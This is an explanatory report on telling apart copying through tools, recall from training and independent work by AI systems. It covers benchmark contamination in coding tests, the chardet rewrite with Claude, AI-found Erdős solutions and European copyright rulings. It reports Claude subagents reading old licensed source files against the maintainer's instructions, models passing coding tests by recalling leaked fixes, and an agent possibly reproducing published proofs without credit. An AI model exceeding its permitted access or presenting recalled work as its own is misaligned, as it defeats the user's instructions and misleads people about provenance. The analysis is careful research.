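The first column of results probably exaggerates the difference, because fixes in the comparison sets seem to change more files. When Claude 3.5 also had a list of file paths, it found at least one changed file for 87.2% of the January tasks, slightly more than the 83.6% for SWE-bench Verified. But it found every changed file for only 43.1% of the January tasks, compared with 76.0% for SWE-bench Verified. The second column is therefore a fairer comparison, and it still shows a large gap.

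The gap could come from memory of these particular bugs or from greater familiarity with the projects. A programmer who knows Django well could guess where its login code is without having seen the fix. Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that such familiarity should also help with other popular projects, but models may be much more familiar with some projects than others. BeetleBox, for instance, includes LangChain, which is far newer than Django.

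*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for more specific memories. The models received a task's identifier and a few pieces of the bug report, with no access to the code. Human experts judged whether they had recalled the affected file or function, the logic of the repair, or details of the patch or tests. Every model showed some evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The second figure is stronger evidence of recall, since a model can often guess a file name from the bug report. The experts could reveal more of the report during the test, which may have made some details easier to infer.

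This kind of memory can help an agent pass tests. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but the task description left out.

### Comparing patches with the published fix

In November 2025, SWE-bench's maintainers compared agents' patches with the published fixes. Their program removed comments, ignored files that the published fix didn't change, and checked whether the agent's patch contained every changed section of the fix word for word. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of the patches in a submission matched, or about 34 of 500, and no ordinary submission exceeded 13%.

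One submission, Honeycomb, appeared to match 78.7% of the time. But its file contained 2,236 patches for a benchmark of 500 tasks, and only 16 of the 500 patches that counted were matches. The maintainers concluded that someone had probably uploaded the wrong file, one that included published fixes.

These results show that agents rarely submitted the published fix unchanged. They don't show how often agents relied on it, because renaming one variable in a copied fix prevents an exact match, and an agent that derives a two-line fix itself may match the published one exactly.

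*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, compares patches with the published fixes in more detail. Of 204 patches that passed, 44 shared no line with the published fix. Among 155 others that the researchers could analyse, 38 made logically equivalent changes in different code, and 90 overlapped with the fix only in part. The researchers found no strong evidence of memorisation but acknowledge that comparing patches can't rule it out. A model might remember how a repair works and write it differently.

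*SWE Atlas* (2026) also reports low similarity between passing patches and the reference solutions. Its researchers checked the agents' tool calls for attempts to look up the solution, which comparing patches alone would miss. They note that Anthropic screened several benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

A high degree of overlap is more informative when the code is long. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents build whole programs from a specification, and the researchers compare the results with the original public code. They split both into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and calculate:

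containment = (sequences that appear in both) / (all sequences in the agent's code)

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |

Eight other models never exceeded 50% overlap with the original code. If the specifications had left only one natural way to write the code, those models' overlaps should have been similarly high. An agent could hardly derive a long program that is 98% identical to the original, so its code probably came from the original in some way.

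*E2E-SWE* treats the overlap as a sign of memorisation, but an agent that downloaded the original code, or found it inside an installed package, would get the same score. The score compares only the finished texts, so it can't show how the agent got the code. Attributing the match to memorisation would also require showing that the agent had no access to the original during the run, using a complete transcript or a securely sealed environment.

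### Searching the training data

If a model's training data is public, anyone can check whether a text was in it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds parts of a response that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. A match shows that the model could have learned the words from those documents, but not that it did, because the same words may be in thousands of other documents or on a page that an agent opened during the run. An exact search also misses facts that the model learned from a document and expressed in other words.

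The developers of most leading models don't publish their full training data, so outsiders can only search public collections that may overlap with it. Liu and colleagues searched two open collections of web text, with more than 8 trillion tokens in total, for the 50 longest passages they had extracted from each book. About 61% of the passages weren't there word for word, including about 90% of those longer than 150 words. When they ignored capitalization and punctuation, only about 13% of the passages were still missing.

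They also found 80 of their 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another collection of pirated books. They argue that models which reproduce hundreds of consecutive words probably trained on complete books, not just excerpts from the web. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which copies the developers used. A text missing from every public collection may still have been in a developer's private training data.

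### Applying the result to an agent's run

An extraction test usually gives the model the true opening of a passage, but an agent starts with a task. A model that can finish a function after seeing its first 50 tokens may never write that opening when given only a bug report. To estimate how likely an agent was to recall a passage, a tester should recreate the run up to the point where the passage appeared, remove the page suspected of supplying it, and let the model continue many times.

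If the model writes the passage in only 1 of 100 attempts, the weights can reproduce it, but recall is an unlikely explanation for a single run in which the agent had just opened the page. If the model writes it in 95 of 100 attempts, recall is a realistic explanation, but the agent may still have copied the text from the page.

If the passage never appears, the earlier formula gives a rough upper limit on *q*. With *q* = 0.03, 100 attempts would produce the passage at least once about 95% of the time, so 100 failures suggest that *q* is below about 0.03 for that prompt. A different prompt might still produce the passage.

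## Two documented disputes over copying and recall

In two recent disputes, one about a Python library and the other about mathematical proofs, people had to decide whether an AI system had copied its work, recalled it or produced something new. The logs were good evidence about copying through tools, but there was much less evidence about recall.

### The chardet rewrite

The Python library chardet guesses a text's encoding, the scheme that turns its bytes into characters. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 as a translation of code from Mozilla. Its licence, the LGPL, lets anyone use and change the code but requires changed versions to carry the same licence. Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012, and it now gets over 130 million downloads a month. In 2015, Python's developers considered adding it to the language's standard library, but the licence ruled it out. As Corbet (2026)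 recounts in *The relicensing of chardet*, Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the licence if there were a way.

The chardet changelog dates version 7.0.0 to 2 March 2026. Blanchard had rewritten the library with Claude in five days, keeping its name and public functions, and released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Pilgrim objected two days later. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes Pilgrim's argument that the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

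The disagreement is about whether version 7 is a derivative work, meaning that it builds on protected parts of the old code. If it is, the LGPL still applies, whether a person or an AI wrote the new code; otherwise, Blanchard can choose the licence. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does, so anyone may write a new program that detects encodings.

Companies that want to replace a program without copying it sometimes use a clean room. The law firm Reed Smith describes the usual arrangement. One team studies the old program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the old code, writes the new program from the specification alone. Records of the process serve as evidence that the second team worked independently. Compaq used this method in 1982 to reproduce the basic software of IBM's personal computer.

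Blanchard's process resembled a clean room in some ways. He wrote the requirements, started Claude in an empty repository, and told it not to look at the old code or use any LGPL code. But he had worked on chardet for over a decade, and Claude had very likely seen it in training. He admits that he didn't have a clean room's separation between two teams, but replies that a clean room is only a means of making sure the result is independent, and that he can show this by measuring the result.

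In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker suggests that AI can act as a neutral party between the person who knows the code and the new program. That works only if the model hasn't also learned the code. Reed Smith leaves open whether a model trained on a program can count as a clean team.

The old code could therefore have reached the new program through files that Claude opened, through its weights, or through Blanchard's own instructions.

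### What the session logs show

Blanchard later published the transcripts of the rewrite and a list of the occasions on which Claude had tried to read old source code. The list gives the following events, all in February 2026:

| Date | Old files | Who initiated it | What Claude took from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | None, because Blanchard refused permission | A subagent | Nothing |
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | The period to which each encoding belongs |
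| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | Which languages use which encodings, and character substitutions |
| 26 February | `__init__.py` from versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Claude, after Blanchard asked for a speed comparison | Names and default values of parameters |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` from version 6.0.0 | Subagents | A threshold, a table of encoding names and details of public functions |

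In his summary, Blanchard attributes the reads to subagents that acted against his instructions in three sessions. His list has five sessions in which Claude read old files, and he had asked for the files in three of them. Elsewhere he mentions that Claude searched the old language models for the names of character sets, but the list omits this search. These differences are small, and he published the material that reveals them, but they are a reason to check the transcripts rather than rely on the summary.

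The last and largest read came when Claude was adding support for some old parameters. Its subagents decided to check how these had worked and fetched all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, including parts of the old design that came from Mozilla. Blanchard acknowledges that this was the kind of exposure he had wanted to prevent. But Claude had finished and committed the detection engine two days earlier, so it can't have copied the engine from this file during that session. Claude could have drawn on the file for the code it wrote afterwards.

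Blanchard also says he wrote most of the file. `git blame` attributes 510 of its lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. These counts are weaker evidence of authorship than they seem, because the command attributes each line to the last person who changed it, so a line that Pilgrim wrote and Blanchard reformatted would count as Blanchard's.

His case is stronger for the files he asked Claude to read. He made every change to `charsets.py` and `create_language_model.py`, and 14 of the 17 changes to `languages.py`. Some character substitutions are identical in the old and new code, and according to the logs, Claude had read them. But a curly quotation mark has only one sensible replacement in an encoding that has only straight ones, so the substitutions would probably have matched even without the old file.

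### What Claude knew without the files

To find out what was in the weights, Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet's design in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running commands. He compared the description with version 5.2.0, the newest available when Claude Opus 4.6 was trained.

Claude knew a lot about how the old program works. It described the two tables the program uses to check whether a sequence of bytes is valid in an encoding. One table sorts bytes into classes, and the other determines what may come next from the class of each new byte. Claude worked through an example in which two bytes are invalid in one encoding but form a Chinese character in another. It also explained how the program uses character frequencies to choose between two encodings when the bytes are valid in both.

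It got the relationships between the program's classes wrong, left out three of its detectors, and gave the wrong formula for confidence in the UTF-8 encoding. It also made up the names `ME_ONE`, `ME_TWO` and `ME_THREE` for states that have only numbers in the real code.

Blanchard takes these errors as evidence that Claude can't reliably reconstruct exact code from training, but they don't establish that, because he asked for a description rather than the code itself. An extraction test on the old files would have shown how much of the code Claude could reproduce. His test does show that Claude's weights held enough of the old design to guide a rewrite, whether or not they held the text.

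If the mistakenly invented names had appeared in the new code, they would have suggested recall, since Claude couldn't have copied them from the old files. But the new program has no such state machine.

### What JPlag and Copydetect measure

Blanchard compared the old and new code with two tools that universities use to detect plagiarism. One of them, JPlag, turns each program into a sequence of structural elements, such as imports, assignments and function calls, and looks for long runs that two programs share. It ignores formatting and variable names, so renaming the variables in a copied function doesn't hide the copy. Its average score accounts for the size of both programs, while its maximum score gives the matching part as a share of the smaller one.

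Copydetect compares individual files. It computes hashes of short overlapping sequences of code, keeps a selection of them as the file's fingerprints, and checks which of them also appear in another file. This method, called winnowing, is also the basis of MOSS, a widely used plagiarism detector from Stanford. The maximum is the score of the most similar file.

| Versions compared | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
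|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% | 71.78% | 99.94% |
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% | 93.75% | 100% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

JPlag's average similarity is a poor guide here. It was only 3.30% between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0, even though Blanchard had kept the detection code unchanged. Version 6.0.0 had about 250,000 more lines of generated language models, so the unchanged code was a small fraction of the total. The maximum similarity is more informative, and it was 1.30% for version 7.0.0.

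That figure comes from three short matches, none of which suggests copying. Blanchard prints all three. One consists of import statements for unrelated things, and another sets up a command-line program in the standard way. In the third, JPlag matched a list of language codes with a series of variables set to `False`.

Copydetect's much higher score of 59% was for a three-line file that starts the program and looks nearly the same in any Python package. The next highest was 25%, for a file that shares some encoding names and a common way of defining data. The old `universaldetector.py` scored 10% against its replacement. Blanchard kept some of the matching text, such as the names of public functions, so that programs using chardet would still work.

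Blanchard considers two of the other matches in that file more substantial. Both versions count null bytes to recognise certain encodings, and both contain a table that replaces some encoding names with others, such as `euc-kr` with `CP949`. He argues that a programmer would arrive at both independently. He may be right about the table, but according to the logs, the subagents that read the old file on 27 February extracted the entries of a table of encoding names called `LEGACY_MAP`. If this is the table that Copydetect matched, Claude probably copied it through a tool, although the table's contents may be facts that nobody owns.

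He also ran `git blame` on version 7.0.0, with an option that looks for lines copied from other files. It attributed all 3,931 lines to Blanchard and none to Pilgrim, although Claude had generated the code. The command traces text through a repository's history, so it can detect a line that a model recalled from its weights only if the text matches an old line closely enough.

Together, the measurements are good evidence that version 7 doesn't contain long copied passages of the old detection code. This applies whether the model read the old code through a tool or recalled it from its weights, because the passages would match the old files equally well either way.

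### What the similarity scores can miss

A low similarity score doesn't prove that a program is independent. Corbet points out that someone could ask a model to rewrite code in a different style, or translate chardet into Lisp. The score would be low, but most people would still say that the new program came from the old one.

One of Blanchard's comparisons supports this concern. JPlag's average score fell to 36.51% between versions 2.3.0 and 3.0.0, a release he describes as mainly tidying names, adding Turkish and adding information about the detected language. Ordinary maintenance can therefore lower the score a great deal, even when the new version clearly continues the old one. The fall to 1.30% in version 7 is far larger, but the scores have to be read alongside the design.

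The designs do differ. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each processing the bytes and keeping its own running score. The new one works through 12 steps, each of which either gives an answer or shortens the list of possible encodings. Blanchard also compared the new program with detectors from Mozilla, Google and IBM. They all check for obvious markers first, discard encodings that don't fit the bytes, and use character statistics to choose among the rest. Similar ideas in chardet 7 may therefore come from the problem itself, just as two programmers might independently write the same fix for a simple bug.

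The maintainer of charset-normalizer, a rival library, offers another explanation. He writes in its documentation that chardet 7 took two of its main ideas without acknowledgment. The first is to start by trying to decode the text with each encoding and discarding those that fail. The second is a measure of how similar two encodings are, which he says uses the same algorithm and threshold in both libraries. The first idea is general enough that many programmers could think of it, but a shared threshold would be better evidence of copying.

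Blanchard's similarity tests covered only earlier versions of chardet, so they don't address this claim. His logs show that Claude installed charset-normalizer to compare its speed, which would have given Claude access to the library's files. Someone could run JPlag on the two libraries and search the transcripts for any attempt to read those files. The result would matter mostly for credit, because charset-normalizer already has the MIT licence.

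### How others judged the dispute

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7 to use that licence. In a comment that Willison quotes, he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right as a matter of copyright. Fontana's view could change if someone found such material.

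Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite but found both sides' arguments credible. Corbet declined to give a legal opinion and warned that if a model's rewrite is enough to remove a licence, other authors could lose the protection of theirs. Ronacher (2026), in *AI And The Ship of Theseus*, called version 7 a new ship that only keeps the old name, while admitting that he had long wanted chardet under a different licence. He understood that Claude had received only the public interface and the tests, but the logs have since shown that it also read several old files.

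Some of the anger was about the name. Meeker and Corbet both suggest that a new library with a different name would have caused less trouble. Blanchard kept the name so that existing users would get the faster version automatically. He later switched from the MIT licence to 0BSD, which is even more permissive, to avoid the question of whether anyone can own AI-generated code. Neither the name nor the licence affects where the code came from.

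Pilgrim's strongest point is that Blanchard and Claude had both been exposed to the old program. But the rule he cites covers modified versions of licensed code, and exposure alone doesn't make new code a modified version. Blanchard's reply is stronger on the new program's text than on the ideas behind it, because he tested the text much more thoroughly.

Blanchard also compiled nearly all of this evidence himself, and he has an interest in the outcome. He chose the similarity tools, wrote the recall test and decided how to describe each session. Anyone can repeat the similarity tests on the public code and read the transcripts, which he says are unredacted. An outsider would find it much harder to establish that no session is missing.

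### Solutions that GPT-5 found by searching

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems in papers spanning decades. Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open. A problem can be marked open just because nobody has told Bloom about a solution.

That month, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems listed as open. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder noted that his wording had made it sound as if GPT-5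 had produced the proofs itself.

Some of the criticism then erred in the other direction about how GPT-5 got the answers. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. GPT-5 replied with generally accurate references, so it had credited other people's work, as instructed.

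The search was still useful. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found its solution at the first attempt. For problem 515, it found a 1984 paper that proves a more general result, so a reader had to recognise that the result covered the question. GPT-5 may have remembered some of these papers before it searched, as agents often do. But it cited a published solution in each case, so readers could tell who had solved the problem without knowing whether the model had remembered the paper.

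### How to sort a proof into found, recalled or new

It is harder to classify a proof that a model presents without citing an earlier one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, faced this problem when Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems marked open. An automated check removed most of the unpromising answers, and mathematicians examined the rest. Their checks amount to these steps:

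1. They check that the proof is correct and answers the question Erdős meant to ask.
2. They look for an earlier solution, first in the agent's citations and then in the literature. If they find none, they treat the proof as new.
3. If they find one, they check whether the agent cited it as the solution or opened it during the run. If so, the agent found the solution.
4. If the agent did neither, they can compare the date of the earlier solution with the end of the model's training. A solution published afterwards can't have been in the training data. The model may have recalled an older one, or worked the proof out again.

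Feng and colleagues call the third result "literature identification" and use "independent rediscovery" when an earlier solution exists but the logs don't show that the agent opened it. Those logs can't establish that the rediscovery was independent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solution could have leaked into the model during training in a way they couldn't detect. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument without crediting it and without anyone noticing.

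Problem 1089 is probably their clearest example. The problem is to find how many points in a high-dimensional space are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Aletheia answered it without opening the 1981 paper that contains the solution, but it repeatedly mentioned that paper's sequel, which has almost the same authors and title, in its reasoning. Feng and colleagues labelled the answer an independent rediscovery under their rules, but wrote that subconscious plagiarism was very likely.

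Problem 397 is less clear. Write *C*(*n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. The question is whether only finitely many different sets of numbers give equal products of these values. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, using this equation for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards:

*C*(*k*) × *C*(2*k* − 2) × *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = *C*(*k* − 1) × *C*(2*k*) × *C*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1)

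With *k* = 3, this becomes 20 × 70 × *C*(50) = 6 × 924 × *C*(49). People later discovered that a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team had contained essentially the same result. The match is weaker evidence of recall than the odd formula makes it appear. If a solver chooses the first two terms on each side and wants the remaining two to use neighbouring numbers, algebra leaves only one possibility, so a model that started the same way would have to reach the same formula.

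GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, also solved problem 397. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the contest question may have been in both models' training data.

For problem 659, the earlier source was a 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer. According to the logs, Aletheia hadn't opened it. The post gave essentially the same result but left out one arrangement of four points, which Aletheia's proof covered. The model may have recalled the main idea, but recalling the post wouldn't have been enough to complete the proof.

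The dates help most with problem 935. Feng and colleagues first counted part of Aletheia's answer as new. The mathematician Wouter van Doorn then noticed that he had posted the same construction on Bloom's website in November 2025, under a different problem. According to the logs, Aletheia hadn't opened that page, and the comment was newer than the base model's training data. So the model almost certainly didn't copy or recall van Doorn's comment, unless the comment was included in later training. But Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and about as hard as a graduate exercise, so the model could have recalled the standard methods and combined them itself.

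Even with logs, researchers can't always tell whether a model copied a proof. A different internal model proved a stronger version of problem 75 with essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper, which the model didn't cite. Feng and colleagues had trouble telling from the logs whether this was rediscovery or plagiarism. They stopped trying when experts told them that Erdős had misstated the problem in the paper the website used.

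### Why a result can stop being new

The number of new results from this study is uncertain. The revised abstract gives five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. The paper's sections list nine in the literature, which leaves four of the thirteen as apparently new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, repeats five, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives four. Someone may yet find an earlier version of one of the apparently new solutions.

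How confidently a proof can be called new depends on how well people have searched for older ones. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how people checked the solution to the first Erdős problem generally recognised as solved by AI alone. The contributor KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems credited to AI, couldn't find one this time. Some people had also doubted that the AI worked without a human's mathematical idea, but the mathematician Terence Tao vouched that it had.

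This uncertainty remains even when a computer has checked the proof. The proof-checking language Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not whether it is new or 50 years old.

AI models have also reportedly produced new mathematics. According to an OpenAI announcement listed in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), one of the company's models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in August OpenAI released results on ten open problems from an unreleased model, all with proofs checked in Lean. An overlooked solution is much less likely for a famous problem that mathematicians have worked on for decades than for an obscure question on Bloom's list. A model may still draw on methods and partial results from its training, as mathematicians draw on their education, but it can't recall a complete proof that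 nobody has written.

### Matching words and matching ideas

Copying is easier to look for in code than in mathematics because copied code usually keeps some of its structure. A proof can keep its central idea while the notation, the order of the steps and every sentence change, so a program that compares text may find nothing. Feng and colleagues relied on experts to recognise that two arguments were essentially the same, and needed van Doorn to notice one of the matches.

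But code has ideas as well as wording, and the unresolved questions about chardet concern its design. There, Blanchard had to argue by comparing methods, much as a mathematician would. The measurements can rule out long recalled passages, but nobody can measure how much Claude's knowledge of the old program influenced its choices in the new one. A model trained before the old program existed would provide a clean comparison, like the one that dates made possible for problem 935, but no such model exists because the library was published in 2006.

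The answer also has different consequences in mathematics and copyright law. The first mathematician to publish a proof gets the credit even if a model later finds it independently, so Feng and colleagues credit rediscovered proofs entirely to the original authors. How the model got the proof matters mainly for judging its ability and whether it plagiarised. Under copyright law, someone who independently writes similar code hasn't copied it, so the code's origin can determine whether they broke the law.

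## How courts have treated retrieval and memorisation

Copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, so when a protected text appears in an AI system's output, a court may need to know where the copies are and who made them. If the model reproduced the text from its weights, there may be a copy in the weights as well as in the output. If a tool fetched the text from the web, the copying happened during the conversation, and the weights may contain none of the text. Most of the rulings so far concern chatbots and generators of images or music, but an agent can also reproduce text in either of these ways.

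### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties in Germany for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour.

GEMA first had to show that the lyrics came from the weights. It switched off ChatGPT's web search and, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, asked for the words or the refrain of a song by its title. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It couldn't have copied them from a web page with search off, or from the question, which contained only a title. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. The court ruled out the remaining explanation, chance, because the texts were too long and complex.

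As in extraction tests, this argument is strong for whole verses but would be weaker for one short line. It mattered just as much that GEMA had disabled search, because ChatGPT could otherwise have fetched the words from a lyrics site. With search on, GEMA might still have won its claim about the output, but the match would not have shown that the model contained a copy.

The court found both kinds of copying, in the models and in the outputs. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect patterns learned from the whole of the training data. The judges considered this distinction irrelevant because it was enough that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model", in whatever form. They relied on EU case law under which something can be a copy even if people need technical aids to perceive the work in it.

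The judges also refused to make GEMA identify which data in the model held each song. Nobody can yet do this, so a claimant who had to would always lose.

OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts to find patterns and other information. EU law allows people to copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them. The court accepted that such analysis can cover word choice and repetition, and that a developer can turn the results into model parameters. But it held that taking in entire lyrics goes further than analysing them.

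The Munich judgment leaves open how easily a model must be able to reproduce a text before the text counts as "reproducibly contained". The judges didn't need to decide whether the term covers memorised passages that a model would practically never write, because simple questions had been enough to produce the lyrics.

GEMA lost on one point, its claim that ChatGPT violated the original authors' personality rights by altering some lyrics and still attributing them to those authors. According to MME (2026), another law firm, the court didn't consider the alterations a serious enough intrusion.

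The judgment isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same Munich chamber has since applied its reasoning to music. On 31 July 2026, it ruled against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). Conventus Law lists four infringements involving six compositions: Suno copied them for training in the United States, its model held memorised copies in Germany, it offered that model to the public, and the model's outputs reproduced the compositions. The training finding rested partly on how Suno got the music. The company had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

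The court compared Suno's model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which discards some information but still holds a recognisable picture or song. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a model stores only approximations. But it's only partly convincing, because an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while a model needs the right prompt and may still produce something else.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

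A week before the GEMA judgment, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The copying for training had taken place outside the UK, so Getty argued that the finished model was itself an "infringing copy".

Taylor Wessing quotes the judge's test, under which an object can be an infringing copy only if it has at some time contained a copy. The judge cited an earlier case in which a computer's working memory was an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. Intangible storage, such as the cloud, could also be an infringing copy, but the weights were not one because, on the evidence, they had never contained any of Getty's pictures.

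That evidence included the sizes of the training collection, about 220 terabytes, and the weights, 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to 1. A model that small can't hold all the images, but it could hold a few. The judge accepted that memorisation can happen, for example with watermarks that appear on many training pictures. But Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorised any of the works in the case.

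The Freelance sees the Suno ruling as directly contradicting this one. Taylor Wessing, writing about GEMA before the Suno ruling, thinks that the German and English approaches are comparable and that the results differ because GEMA proved memorisation and Getty didn't. The evidence does explain most of the difference, but the legal tests also differ. The Munich court asked whether someone could get the work out of the model, while the English judge asked whether the model had ever stored it. An English claimant with good extraction results would still have to persuade a court that being able to extract a work implies that the model stored it.

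### Like Company v Google

In a Hungarian case about Google's chatbot Gemini, the evidence was weak for both retrieval and memorisation. Like Company, which runs news sites, claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and copied them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Its claim rests on a right, separate from copyright, that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. The Budapest court sent the Court of Justice of the European Union two questions about training and two about answers.

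An independent adviser called an Advocate General may propose a solution before the judges decide such a case. In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar finds that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, but he presumes that the chatbot used them to answer questions (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He therefore advises the judges to reject the training questions as hypothetical and concentrate on retrieval.

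The evidence that Gemini retrieved the articles was thin too. Like Company gave only one example, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. In July 2023, one of the company's sites reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. An unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini described a pool 25 by 15 metres and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and mentioned critics of the project. None of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size with a level floor would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

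Gemini must have made these details up or taken them from somewhere else. The parts that did match the article might not prove much either, because the user's question had already named the singer, the site and the plan. It's reasonable to presume that a chatbot looks up the news when asked about it, but a record of the pages Gemini fetched for this question would be much better evidence.

Legal scholars had criticised the case for these gaps before the opinion. The European Copyright Society called the Hungarian court's request "factually murky", and Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the link between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best". TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* (2026) pointed out that an answer drawn from a live search may not depend on the training data at all, and criticised Szpunar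 for using "training" and "RAG" interchangeably at the hearing in March.

At the same hearing, a judge asked Google's lawyers about memorisation. As Hong reported for Courthouse News, one lawyer conceded that memorisation can't be completely ruled out in a statistical system, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

### Szpunar's tests for the two routes

For retrieved articles, Szpunar's test protects a publisher's way of telling a story but not the facts in it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the outcome depends on whether the chatbot got access to the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, and on whether the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Rijo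 reads the opinion as treating either factor as enough for an infringement.

If that reading is right, an answer that contains only facts can still infringe if the chatbot accessed its source unlawfully. Two chatbots could give identical answers, one after opening a free page and the other after getting round a paywall, and only the second would infringe. An investigator could identify the second chatbot from a log of its tool calls, but not by comparing the answers with the article.

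The second factor depends mainly on comparing texts. A publisher would still have to show that the chatbot retrieved the article, or persuade the court to presume that it did, because Szpunar designed the test for retrieval. The separate right to make an article available to the public is generally infringed only if the article's expression is systematically recognisable in answers on the subject, so one close paraphrase wouldn't normally be enough.

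Google had argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible implicitly permit chatbots to use them. Szpunar rejected this, according to Rijo, but thought the dolphin answer probably didn't infringe.

Although Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical, he answered them at length. He accepts that training involves making copies but considers these generally lawful under the text and data mining exception. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), the main conditions are that developers don't collect texts from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, don't bypass technical protection, and respect a rightholder's machine-readable objection.

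Scholars disagree about whether training a model counts as reproduction. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, which lists Google as a funder, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that it doesn't, because training encodes statistical patterns. They also say that more evidence on the technical steps would be valuable. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may be reproduction.

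Szpunar's view of training seems to conflict with the GEMA judgment, where the same exception didn't help OpenAI, but the two are compatible if the exception covers the copies a developer makes to train a model and not an entire song that remains in the finished model. The Court of Justice may not settle this soon. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges saw no need to refer the question and noted that the Hungarian case would clarify it. But if the Court of Justice follows Szpunar's advice, it will leave the training questions unanswered.

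The opinion doesn't bind the judges, though KIberblick notes that they often follow such opinions. The judges have begun deliberating, but *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) described the case as still before the court on 16 November 2026.

### Two American cases

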